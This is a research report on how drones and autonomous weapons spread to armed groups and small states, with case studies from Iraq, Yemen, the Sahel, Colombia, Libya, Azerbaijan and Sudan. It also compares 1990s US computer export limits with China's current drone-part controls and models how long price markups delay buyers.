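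*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies the theory to AI and argues that low unit costs and civilian demand should speed up its spread. Training an algorithm takes a lot of computing power, but running a trained one takes far less, so the software can spread easily. If Horowitz is right, cheap parts should bring many new users quickly, and the differences between them should come mostly from how they are organized.

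The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli expected the spread of drones to matter much less. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) compared counting drones without considering their supporting infrastructure to counting a country's trains without looking at its railway lines. Most states had no communications satellites, so they could not fly drones much beyond 100 kilometres. The Gillis also thought few states could build a good drone, since even France had tried for almost 15 years before buying an American one. Armed groups already had mortars and car bombs, which were "much more cost effective". On this view, cheap parts would help many states and armed groups obtain drones but would affect few battles.

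Both theories give organization a large role, but the Gillis dispute some of Horowitz's evidence for it. Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups and found that older ones were less likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he counted every group that didn't adopt it as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. They added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the army each group was fighting. The effect of organization then lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor indicator of motive. The Gillis accept that their measure is imperfect.

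The same difficulty arises with autonomous weapons. A group without them may lack the money or the skill, or may have no use for them.

### How fast armed groups have taken up drones

ACLED, which compiles reports of political violence around the world, counts 469 armed groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. A single attack is enough for a group to be counted, so the total shows how easy drones are to get but doesn't measure how well groups use them.

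If most of the other 411 groups began between 2021 and 2024, that was about 100 new users a year. Fewer groups than that started in 2025, but the number of attacks grew very quickly in several places:

| Attacks recorded | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartels | 5 | 107 | 233 | 260 (first half) | | |
| Colombia, ACLED | | | | | 38 | 149 |
| Colombia, defence ministry | | | | 0 | 61 | 333 |
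| African insurgents | | | | | about 20 | nearly 60 |

The Mexican figures come from *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), the Colombian figures from The Guardian, and the African figures from ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. The two Colombian series differ by more than a factor of two for the same year, so comparisons between countries are very rough. The growth within each series is more reliable.

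Falling prices can't explain such fast growth in drone attacks. A typical Ukrainian FPV drone got about 12 percent cheaper a year between 2023 and 2025, while ACLED's count of drone attacks in Colombia almost quadrupled in a single year. If price alone were responsible, each 1 percent drop would have had to increase attacks by about 11 percent. Colombian groups may not buy the same drones, but the price of other small drones would have had to collapse to explain the increase. More likely, these groups could already afford drones and learned how to use them from one another and from the war in Ukraine.

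Kempkey and her co-authors likewise conclude that what has spread between conflicts so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge". They mention reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but note that the attacks in Mexico had multiplied before those reports appeared.

### The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria

In October 2016 a bomb hidden in an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the following spring the group was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In September 2017 there were only seven reported sightings of its drones.

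The group bought ordinary camera drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, then modified them in its workshops. Pilots flew them, and Rassler describes no autonomous targeting. A good camera drone cost about $1,000 at the time. Losing one in each of 100 attacks a month would have cost about $1.2 million a year, a trivial sum for a group raising hundreds of millions from oil and taxes.

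The Islamic State's drone programme depended on organization and territory. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage, in *The Islamic State Drone Program*, describe it as highly centralized, with its own structures for training and for buying and modifying drones. *On the Horizon* notes that the group could test drones over deserts and cities where it met little opposition. The group lost Mosul in July 2017 and Raqqa in October, and its bombing campaign collapsed even though drones kept getting cheaper and better.

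The group also has a reputation for swarms that the evidence doesn't support. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 RUSI paper by O'Neill and two colleagues, repeats a claim that the group used 70 armed drones in a nearly simultaneous attack in December 2016. The American general Raymond Thomas, whom Rassler quotes, spoke of "70 drones in the air" over 24 hours in early 2017, with 12 overhead at one point. He was describing separate flights over a day, and some of the 70 drones may have been filming. Rassler also says the drones killed few people. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage think the group's main innovation was using them for propaganda.

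Still, no African insurgency has come close to the Islamic State's pace. In 2025, all African insurgencies together carried out about as many recorded drone attacks as the Islamic State did in one month of spring 2017, even though its drones were worse and more expensive. Organization explains this gap much more easily than price does, which supports Horowitz.

### The Houthis and their supplier

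The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have the most capable drones of any group considered here. Their weapons include Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, and their own versions of it. Between November 2023 and the end of 2024 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles. War on the Rocks puts the cost to shipping companies and the US Navy in the billions of dollars.

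The Houthis owe this capability mainly to Iran. O'Neill reports that Iran has given them weapons and expertise, and that Britain presented evidence of this to the United Nations in 2023. The extent of Iran's help makes it hard to judge what the group can do alone. For example, the Houthis claimed the attack that damaged two Saudi oil plants in September 2019, but Iranian forces reportedly helped and may have launched it themselves.

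The price of parts can matter little to a group with a state patron. Hezbollah, another group that Iran supports, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004, according to *On the Horizon*. Batteries and sensors then cost many times what they do now. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues find in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (2025) that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, the region where states have given such groups the most support.

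The Houthis' long-range drones are also a problem for the Gillis' theory. A drone that follows a preset route by satellite navigation needs no communications satellite, because nobody has to steer it. Simple automation has replaced the infrastructure that the Gillis thought would keep such weapons out of reach. It doesn't make the Shahed an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the coordinates.

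The Houthis may have an autonomous weapon of another kind. In 2019 and 2020 the US Navy seized Iranian 358 anti-aircraft missiles on their way to Yemen. Analysts believe this missile circles an area and attacks aircraft that its sensors detect. If it attacks without an operator's approval, it meets the definition, but how it works in practice is not publicly known. O'Neill says that several Iranian drones can reportedly find and attack ground or air targets by themselves, and considers Iran's willingness to share technology a serious risk. An armed group is therefore more likely to receive its first well-documented autonomous weapon from a state than to build it from cheap parts.

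### Insurgents in the Sahel and Colombia

The most active drone users among African insurgents are Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, and the Azawad Liberation Front, a Malian rebel movement. Together they carried out more than half of the attacks that ADF Magazine's analysts counted in 2025. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes how groups across the continent have moved from scouting with drones to attacking with them.

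Counts of JNIM's drone use differ. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites ACLED's figure of at least 69 strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence by the group across the Sahel in three years. The larger figure probably covers more kinds of incident and more countries.

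Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which operates around Lake Chad, has used drones much less. Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reports ten ISWAP drone strikes since 2024 in Nigeria and three neighbouring countries.

These groups mostly buy commercial quadcopters and arm them, with modest results so far. ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) describes four simultaneous ISWAP assaults on Nigerian positions in October 2025 in which armed drones played a key part. The attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base, but lost 50 fighters and had to retreat. This fits the pattern the Gillis describe, in which a group has drones but can't win much with them.

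The one claim about AI comes from an analyst, Lyammouri, quoted in *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, an Al Jazeera article reposted by Dutch Caribbean News. He says AI tools that work offline help fighters' drones avoid detection and jamming. But the only tool the article names is a general language model, which the groups also use for searches, pictures and press releases. Nothing in the article suggests that the drones choose whom to attack.

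In Colombia, almost every major armed group was believed to have armed drones by 2025. They used them in 41 municipalities that year, up from 12 the year before, mostly against police, army patrols and rival groups. These groups have long experience with explosives, and their income from cocaine and illegal gold makes them among the insurgents most able to afford guided drones at Ukrainian prices of about $450. Yet the reported attacks show no sign of autonomy.

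The most likely reason is that they don't need it, because rural road patrols and village police stations seldom have jammers. Pilots can also do a lot with ordinary equipment. O'Neill points out that cheap drones that direct mortar and artillery fire are already devastating, and that armed groups can learn to use them this way without a development programme.

### What the UN report on Libya established

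In March 2021 the United Nations published a report by the panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya. Many newspapers took it as evidence of the first killing by an autonomous drone. The panel described fighting in spring 2020, when the internationally recognized government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of General Khalifa Haftar.

According to the panel, drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* quotes this phrase but reverses the sides, saying that Haftar's soldiers used the drones.

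In the same passage, the panel named several kinds of weapon, including large armed drones, which have pilots, and the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not say which weapon hit which convoy, whether any Kargu-2 had picked its own target, or whether one had killed anybody. The words "remotely engaged" describe an attack by a human operator at least as well as an autonomous one.

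O'Neill notes that others have disputed the specifics and that it's unclear how much autonomy the Kargu is designed to use. The manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack. Even a recovered drone might not settle the matter unless investigators could read its software settings and flight records.

The panel established that Kargu-2s had reached Libya in breach of the embargo. Turkey was willing to supply them, so the Tripoli government did not build them or wait for parts to get cheaper.

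### Small states that buy and small states that build

Almost a dozen countries had armed drones in 2016, according to Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016). The Hoover Institution now says that more than 90 countries have drones of some kind and that over half of them are developing or buying armed ones. Most of the buyers have little or no aerospace industry.

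Andrea and Mauro Gilli underestimated how quickly new producers would appear. They wrote in 2016 that Turkey had not managed to make its own version of the Predator, an American armed drone then about 20 years old. Four years later, Turkish Bayraktar TB2s were destroying Armenian tanks and air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh. A small state no longer has to build the supporting infrastructure itself, because the seller provides ground stations and training along with the aircraft.

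Azerbaijan fought that war mainly with weapons it had bought. It had oil money and had spent years acquiring Israeli drones before it added the TB2. Its best-known loitering munition was the Israeli Harop, which circles over an area before diving on a target. O'Neill says the Harop flies to the area by itself but needs human control at all times, so it isn't an autonomous weapon.

Azerbaijan also owns the Harpy, an older weapon from the same company, which is autonomous. The Harpy searches for radar signals that match a stored list and dives on the source without human approval. It could do this decades ago because a radar reveals its position by transmitting, so the weapon needs a radio receiver rather than lidar or image recognition. Few civilian devices use the same frequencies, so the risk of hitting the wrong target is fairly low. O'Neill calls the Harpy arguably the most successful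 autonomous weapon by export sales, and lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey among its other users.

Azerbaijan won the war through tactics as well as money. Its army used drones to prepare the way for conventional assaults and flew old biplanes as bait to make Armenian air defences reveal their positions. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues describe air warfare in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) as an enduring competition between hiding and finding, and Azerbaijan was much better at it than Armenia.

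Other buyers have had problems without such preparation. The Gillis write that the Iraqi air force's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers. According to O'Neill, Saudi Arabia, one of the world's richest arms buyers, allegedly acquired armed drones haphazardly because it had no overall strategy and regional commanders influenced the purchases.

Sudan is a more recent and much poorer buyer. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that the army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. Its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, gets its drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. By ACLED's count, drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025. Deaths rose by 600 percent in a year while attacks rose by 81 percent, so the average attack became more than three times as deadly. Bigger weapons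 from abroad or strikes on more crowded places are likelier explanations for this than cheaper parts, which would be expected to increase the number of attacks rather than the deaths per attack.

The UAE reportedly bought the Chinese Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter drone that can search for and identify targets, although an operator can apparently stop a mission. It also set up EDGE, a state-backed group that develops weapons and has become one of the world's larger arms exporters. In 2022 an EDGE company presented the Hunter 2S, a swarm of loitering munitions. If the swarm works as its promotional video shows, a person selects the targets and the munitions divide them up among themselves.

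States can also start local production by assembling another country's designs. Azerbaijan has done this for years with Israeli drones, in a joint venture with an Israeli company. This gives a state some control over its supply, but it still depends on its partner for the design and the parts that are harder to make. Ukraine, which is fighting a large war and has many skilled engineers, has taken local production of small drones much further. A state at peace that needs a few hundred drones has little reason to do the same when it can order them from Turkey or China.

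### How far RUSI expected each kind to spread

O'Neill divides autonomous weapons into "minimum viable product", "military off the shelf" and "boutique", which roughly mean improvised, ready-made and high-end.

| Category | Likely users | Likelihood of spread | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised, from civilian parts and software | Armed groups, criminals, weak armies | Very high | Low in small numbers, medium at scale |
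| Ready-made, sold by arms companies | States and larger armed groups | High | Higher |
| High-end, such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets | The richest few states | Low | Very high |

The spread of autonomous weapons depends on what O'Neill calls "adoption advantage". A buyer has to expect that the weapon will work at least as well as people or existing weapons in the same role, cost less, and be easy enough to develop and use. Strong armies have good alternatives, so they need a large improvement before they switch. A smaller improvement is enough for armed groups, but they organize such projects less systematically and may fail to make full use of the technology.

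The paper predicts that high-end systems will stay with a few states because they cost billions to develop and their owners have good reasons not to share them. Nothing since 2024 has contradicted this. Ready-made drones have spread widely, as predicted, although most of the drones in use are flown by human pilots. The prediction about improvised weapons looks weaker, because armed groups have improvised many drones but, almost three years on, there is still no well-documented case of one that picks its own targets.

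According to the paper, one possible explanation is that armed groups could obtain the software, hardware and expertise for a basic autonomous weapon if they saw a benefit, but that they and small states probably could not collect enough training data for every target the weapon might meet, except in very simple settings. Mosul was such a setting because the Islamic State's enemies had only two types of tank there, so its software would have needed to recognize only those. The group still used pilots, which suggests that the lack of a benefit mattered as much as the lack of data.

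The paper's forecast is less solid than its neat categories suggest, because it rests on published sources and interviews with three experts, and because it defines autonomous weapons broadly. Under its definition, a weapon can count as autonomous even if it can't tell one target from another. Some simple devices would qualify, so the "very high" rating is easier to justify for crude weapons than for a drone that recognizes a vehicle.

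### Which limit held in each case

| Buyer | Source of supply | Documented autonomy | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–2017 | Bought and modified | None | Organization and territory |
| Houthis | Iran, and local production | Preset routes, possibly the 358 missile | State patron |
| JNIM and ISWAP | Bought and modified | None | Skill |
| Colombian armed groups | Probably bought and modified | None | Lack of need |
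| Tripoli government, 2020 | Turkey | Unproven | State patron |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Israel and Turkey, some local assembly | Harpy | Money and skill |
| Sudan's army | Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt | None reported | State patrons |
| UAE | Bought and made at home | Unclear | Money |

Price did not keep any of these armed groups from getting small drones, even in 2016, but it still matters for larger weapons. A TB2 costs millions of dollars, and an insurgent group that had the money would still need a government willing to allow the sale. A state with enough money can buy a ready-made weapon within months, but Saudi Arabia's experience suggests that building the organization to use it takes much longer.

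The difficulty of getting explosives has held back individuals and small cells in peaceful countries, but it hardly limits insurgencies in countries full of weapons. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* (2018) expected drone attacks to be limited by the difficulty of getting military munitions or making substitutes. Cheaper processors don't remove that difficulty. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) judged that a drone attack by an individual or small cell would probably kill far fewer people than a shooting or an attack with a vehicle.

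Horowitz's theory fits the armed groups better than the Gillis' does. Hundreds of groups acquired drones based on civilian technology within a few years, and the best-organized groups benefited most. The Gillis were right that owning drones is a poor measure of power, as ISWAP's losses suggest, but wrong about how much infrastructure a buyer would need. Neither theory gives enough weight to patrons, who can supply money, weapons and training at once.

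Armed groups that buy their own drones may not use autonomous guidance because they lack the skill or because they don't need it, and it is hard to tell which. This is the Gillis' old objection to Horowitz. Jamming may soon provide a test. African armies are already hurrying to find ways to counter drones, according to ADF Magazine. If they and Colombia's army deploy jammers widely and drone attacks drop, the groups probably lack the skill to adapt. If the groups respond with final-approach guidance, as Ukraine did, they had not needed it before, and the need would have come from their enemies' defences rather than from cheaper parts.

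## Export controls on computers in the 1990s and on drone parts today

Between 1992 and 2002, the United States raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence almost a thousandfold, because ordinary chips kept reaching the limit. China now requires licences for some drones and for certain engines and sensors, but its rules mostly do not cover the ordinary cameras, small processors and batteries in cheap drones. If a part gets 20 percent cheaper each year, a control that doubles its price makes a buyer wait about three years longer to afford it, provided that nobody else starts selling it.

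### Computer limits from 1992 to 2002

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies closely restricted computer sales to communist countries. This policy became unworkable for personal computers because factories around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models. It continued to restrict supercomputers, which governments used to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. Japan was the only other country with strong supercomputer makers, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales.

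In the 1990s, officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they calculated from its hardware. A model above the limit needed a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, trace how the limit rose:

| Date | Limit without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
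| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996, these figures are for civilian buyers in about 50 countries that worried the US government, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit, at first 2,000 MTOPS, until the government merged the two limits in 2000. Western allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing.

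The limit doubled every year on average, although the early increases were also due to a change of policy after the Cold War. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many desktops would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

The government sometimes raised the limit before computers that fast were widely available. In 2002 it reportedly chose 190,000 MTOPS because a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach that level. Only one of the ten companies that Congress's auditors surveyed had such a server, according to IT World Canada.

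### Finding the lowest limit that still works

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a government-commissioned study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). It argued that a control makes sense only if important military tasks require fast computers, hostile states know how to use them, and sellers can keep track of the machines.

They then looked for the fastest computer that such a state could get despite export controls. It could build one at home or obtain a Western model that had become too common to track, and the speed of the faster one was the lowest sensible limit. A lower limit would burden exporters without restricting what the state could get. By 1995 the Western models were faster, because workstation makers had started putting many processors into one cabinet.

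Several features helped the researchers judge which machines sellers could still track. The table applies some of them to lidar today.

| Feature | Hard to control in 1995 | Lidar in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a rack or on a desk, needs no special room | About 600 grams for a long-range car unit |
| Number in use | More than about 200 to several thousand | 4.3 million shipped by Hesai alone |
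| Price of the cheapest version | Under about $500,000 | About $125 for an average car unit |
| Sales channel | Dealers and resellers | Mostly carmakers, who then sell the cars |

Lidar is now far harder to control than those computers were. Hesai shipped about 4,200 units in 2020 and 14,000 in 2021, so lidar makers probably lost the ability to track every unit around that time. Ordinary cameras and batteries became too numerous to track decades ago.

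Goodman and colleagues assumed that governments could no longer control the spread of a computer model about two years after it went on sale, once many were in use and owners had begun reselling them. On that assumption, the lowest workable threshold for export controls in mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

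The highest sensible limit depended on what the computers were for. The researchers asked engineers for the slowest machine that could do each military task. Above the uncontrollable range, they found a cluster of research and development tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a cluster of military operations, such as defending ships against missiles, at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have covered both clusters without restricting machines that were already too widespread to control.

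That gap could not last long, because ordinary computers get faster and better software reduces the computing power a fixed task needs, as it later did for image recognition. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, had used a supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military applications were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000.

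They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year. The government took three and a half years to announce the next increase. By then, according to their forecast, computers rated at 7,000 MTOPS had been uncontrollable for roughly two years.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the most detailed criticism in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO objected that Goodman and colleagues had no data to show that the machines were uncontrollable and had never estimated what tracking them would cost. They had also not assessed whether countries such as China could put the computers to military use, because the government didn't collect that information systematically. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when Goodman and colleagues considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

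The new limits cut the number of licences the Commerce Department approved for fast computers from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sent 77 such machines to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

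By the end of the decade, the control was failing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A research centre in India had one. Scientists at a US nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the control on single machines still somewhat hindered buyers who had to do without them.

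GAO's two criticisms are compatible. In 1998 it found that the government hadn't shown that the controls were useless, and in 2000 it found that controlling computers one at a time had become ineffective.

GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and the think tank CSIS all recommended dropping MTOPS as a measure, but Congress moved more slowly. A 1998 law required officials to inspect exported computers above a set speed in the middle group of countries. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines no longer fast enough to need control. In May 2003 the House still voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law. The Wassenaar group of exporting states agreed on a new measure of computing speed in December 2005.

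### Foreign availability as a legal test

US regulations let an exporter argue that a national-security control is pointless because the buyer can get the product elsewhere. According to eCFR, the Commerce Department then has to decide whether four conditions hold:

- The buyer's country can actually get the product.
- The source is outside the United States.
- The quality is comparable, which includes function, performance and service life.
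- The quantity is large enough to make the control ineffective.

For a country on the government's list of controlled destinations, the condition on quantity requires that foreign suppliers be able to meet the country's military needs, so a few samples are not enough. Even if all four conditions hold, the president can keep the control for national security reasons, but must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to cut off the supply. The list of controlled destinations is out of date. It still includes Ukraine and six NATO members, among them Estonia and Romania, but not Iran.

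GAO applied the test to computers in 1998 and found that foreign availability was low. Only Japan, Germany and Britain made comparable machines for sale, and all three had similar controls. US officials believed that the best Chinese-built computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and the best Indian- and Russian-built ones at about 2,000. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept because goods now crossed borders easily.

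GAO looked at who else made the computers, while the Commerce Department also considered whether anyone could keep track of them. Even when only one country makes a product, it can be impossible to control if the manufacturer sells millions of units.

A US restriction on cheap lidar or basic thermal cameras would almost certainly fail the legal test, since Chinese companies sell both in large numbers. It is less clear whether a Chinese restriction on the same parts would fail, because an army might struggle to find enough of them elsewhere at a similar price. An armed group that needs a few hundred would have a much easier time, so a control that works against a state at war may do little against a militia.

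### China's controls on drones and their parts

China is the largest maker of small drones and of many of their parts, so its export rules matter more than any other country's. It first controlled drone exports in 2002 and has extended the rules several times since 2023:

| Announced | Main changes |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for certain engines, infrared cameras, radars, targeting lasers, radios and anti-drone systems, and temporary limits on some consumer drones |
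| December 2023 | New restrictions on exporting lidar technology |
| July 2024 | Precise motion sensors added, temporary limits removed, and a ban on exporting any other civilian drone for military use |
| August 2026 | Strict case-by-case review of all controlled drone exports to the United States |
| October 2026 | Licences for autopilots, long-endurance drones and certain engines, with easier exports of some common civilian products |

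The 2023 rules took effect that September. CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes a government spokesperson describing controls on high-performance drones as an "international norm". The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) lists the classes of parts that needed a licence if they met certain specifications. JURIST's *China heightens drone export regulations amid global concerns* (2023) reports that the temporary limits on consumer drones were supposed to last two years. The government removed them after one year.

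These rules mostly leave out cheap drones, much as the American limit left out ordinary computers. According to Yicai Global's *China to Tighten Drone Export Controls*, the 2023 limits covered drones that could fly for at least 30 minutes, weighed more than 7 kilograms loaded or 4 kilograms empty, and had specific capabilities. The state-run Global Times reports that the 2024 notice covered drones with engines of more than 16 kilowatts. The 900-gram camera drone in the section on batteries uses about 0.1 kilowatts.

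The ban on exports for military use applies to smaller drones, and Fortune (2024) reports that it also covers drones for terrorist activities. The ban is worded broadly, but it depends on the exporter knowing what the buyer intends to do with the drones. American computer companies had the same difficulty after 1996, when they had to distinguish civilian from military customers in China. GAO found that the companies' records often named a reseller instead of the final user.

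The lidar restriction, by contrast, covers know-how. It is among the changes to China's catalogue of restricted technologies listed by the French embassy's economic service in Beijing (Ambassade de France en Chine, 2024). Hesai can still sell sensors abroad, but the restriction may make it harder for foreign companies to learn to make them as cheaply. China could therefore remain the main supplier for longer, which would make any later control on the sensors themselves more effective.

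In August 2026 China began strict individual review of controlled drones, parts and technologies exported to American buyers and stopped allowing simpler licensing for these exports, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). US law already barred makers in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program from using Chinese parts, so both governments are pushing American drone makers towards other suppliers.

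China's latest revision of its drone export controls took effect on 18 November 2026. It covers complete aircraft, critical components, software and technology above set thresholds (DIGITIMES, *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies*, 2026). It also simplifies exports of some products that have become common in civilian use (Chen, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026). The US Commerce Department gave much the same reason for raising its limits on computer exports in the 1990s.

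Ukraine welcomed the revision because it covers parts of the Shahed-type drones that Russia builds, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). But the rules require a licence rather than banning sales to Russia. Vivdych (2026), in *Licensed, not banned*, reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner found the drones' engines on the new list and sees an opportunity for Kyiv. The effect will depend largely on which licences Beijing approves, and it is too early to judge after less than three weeks of enforcement.

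### Western controls on Russia and on large drones

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have taken a different approach to Russia, sharing a list of the goods that its arms makers need most. Since 2024 the list has had 50 customs categories, with integrated circuits at the top. These categories are broad, so a cheap processor can fall into the same category as a fast one.

This kind of list doesn't need constant updating as chips improve, because it restricts goods more by destination than by performance. But it needs cooperation from countries that make or resell the goods. China has not joined the Western controls, so Russia can buy comparable parts there. It can also obtain Western parts through traders in third countries.

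The United States has loosened its export policy on large drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 states that dates from 1987, treats a drone much like a missile if it can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse most exports of such drones. In September 2025 the US State Department announced that it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

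Supporters of this change argued that buyers could already get armed drones from other countries. China is not a member and has sold large armed drones for years, and Turkey's TB2 carries too little to fall into the strictest category. American companies were therefore losing sales to foreign suppliers, while their government's restraint did not keep drones from buyers. Opponents argue that each exception weakens the norm for other members. The change mainly affects states that can pay millions of dollars per aircraft.

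### Measured effects on prices and supply

The best evidence on prices concerns Russia. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters nearly doubled their prices for controlled goods sold to Russian buyers but raised them by only about a tenth for other customers. Russia's prices rose by roughly 70 percent relative to everyone else's. Part of the difference may be due to Russian buyers moving to more expensive models.

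Foreign parts in captured weapons show that export controls leak, but they are a poor measure of how much. Researchers at RUSI examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems in 2022 and found about 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) notes that Russia's Lancet attack drone tracks targets with an American computing module. Many of the components RUSI found had probably reached Russia before the 2022 controls, and a count of parts in captured weapons leaves out the weapons that Russia could not build because it lacked the parts.

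Ukraine shows how a buyer adapts to an unreliable supplier. In March 2025 a Ukrainian company delivered 1,000 FPV drones it had assembled from locally made components. But Hood reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* that the industry still depends on critical Chinese parts, and points to a waiver of EU procurement rules as a sign of this. Locally made motors may still contain Chinese magnets, and locally assembled batteries usually contain imported cells.

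The figures on delay are weaker evidence of the controls' effect. Ukrainian makers sometimes wait six months for components, but that includes ordinary shipping and production times. Drone Dominance deliveries in the United States were late partly because of Washington's own rule against Chinese parts, although Chinese export controls may add to the shortage.

### How much time a control buys

A simple formula gives the delay if a control raises the price of a part without stopping its sale. Suppose the part costs P0 today and its price falls at a continuous rate m. Without the control, it reaches a buyer's threshold T after

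ln(P0 / T) / m

years. If the control multiplies the price by k, the wait becomes

ln(k · P0 / T) / m

Subtracting the first from the second gives

delay = ln(k) / m

The starting price and the threshold both cancel out. If the price falls by 20 percent a year, m is −ln 0.8, or 0.223. Doubling the price delays when it reaches the threshold by ln 2 / 0.223, or about 3.1 years. At the same rate, the relative price rise of about 70 percent for Russia would delay it by about 2.4 years.

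The table uses the central rates from the combined estimate. It ignores the memory shortage, which is keeping computer prices high for now.

| Part | Yearly price fall | Delay if price rises by half | Delay if price doubles | Delay if price rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 8% | 4.9 years | 8.3 years | 19 years |
| Thermal camera | 10% | 3.8 years | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| Lidar | 20% | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 7.2 years |
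| Onboard computer | 38% | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |

Export controls cause the shortest delays for parts whose prices are falling fastest. They also have diminishing returns, because doubling the delay requires squaring the factor by which controls raise the price. For lidar, quadrupling the price causes a delay of about six years, and raising it 16-fold causes a delay of about 12.

The delay for a whole machine can be shorter or longer than the delay for its parts. In the central case, the $3,393 ground robot from the combined estimate falls to $2,300 in 2033. Doubling the price of its lidar delays this by only two years, to 2035, because lidar is just one part of the cost. Doubling the price of every part delays it to 2039, because the robot's fixed costs make the total fall very slowly in the 2030s.

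### When the delay disappears

A price increase does not delay a buyer who can still afford the part. The robot, for example, would stay below the $5,000 threshold even if every part cost twice as much. Raising the price of a camera from $10 to $20 hardly changes the price of a drone. The Islamic State's drones cost so little compared with its income that doubling their price would not have stopped the group from getting them.

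New suppliers can also end the delay early. If one appears two years after the part would have become affordable without the control, and charges the uncontrolled price, the control delays access by two years, however large the markup was. If the supplier is ready before the part would have become affordable, the control causes no delay.

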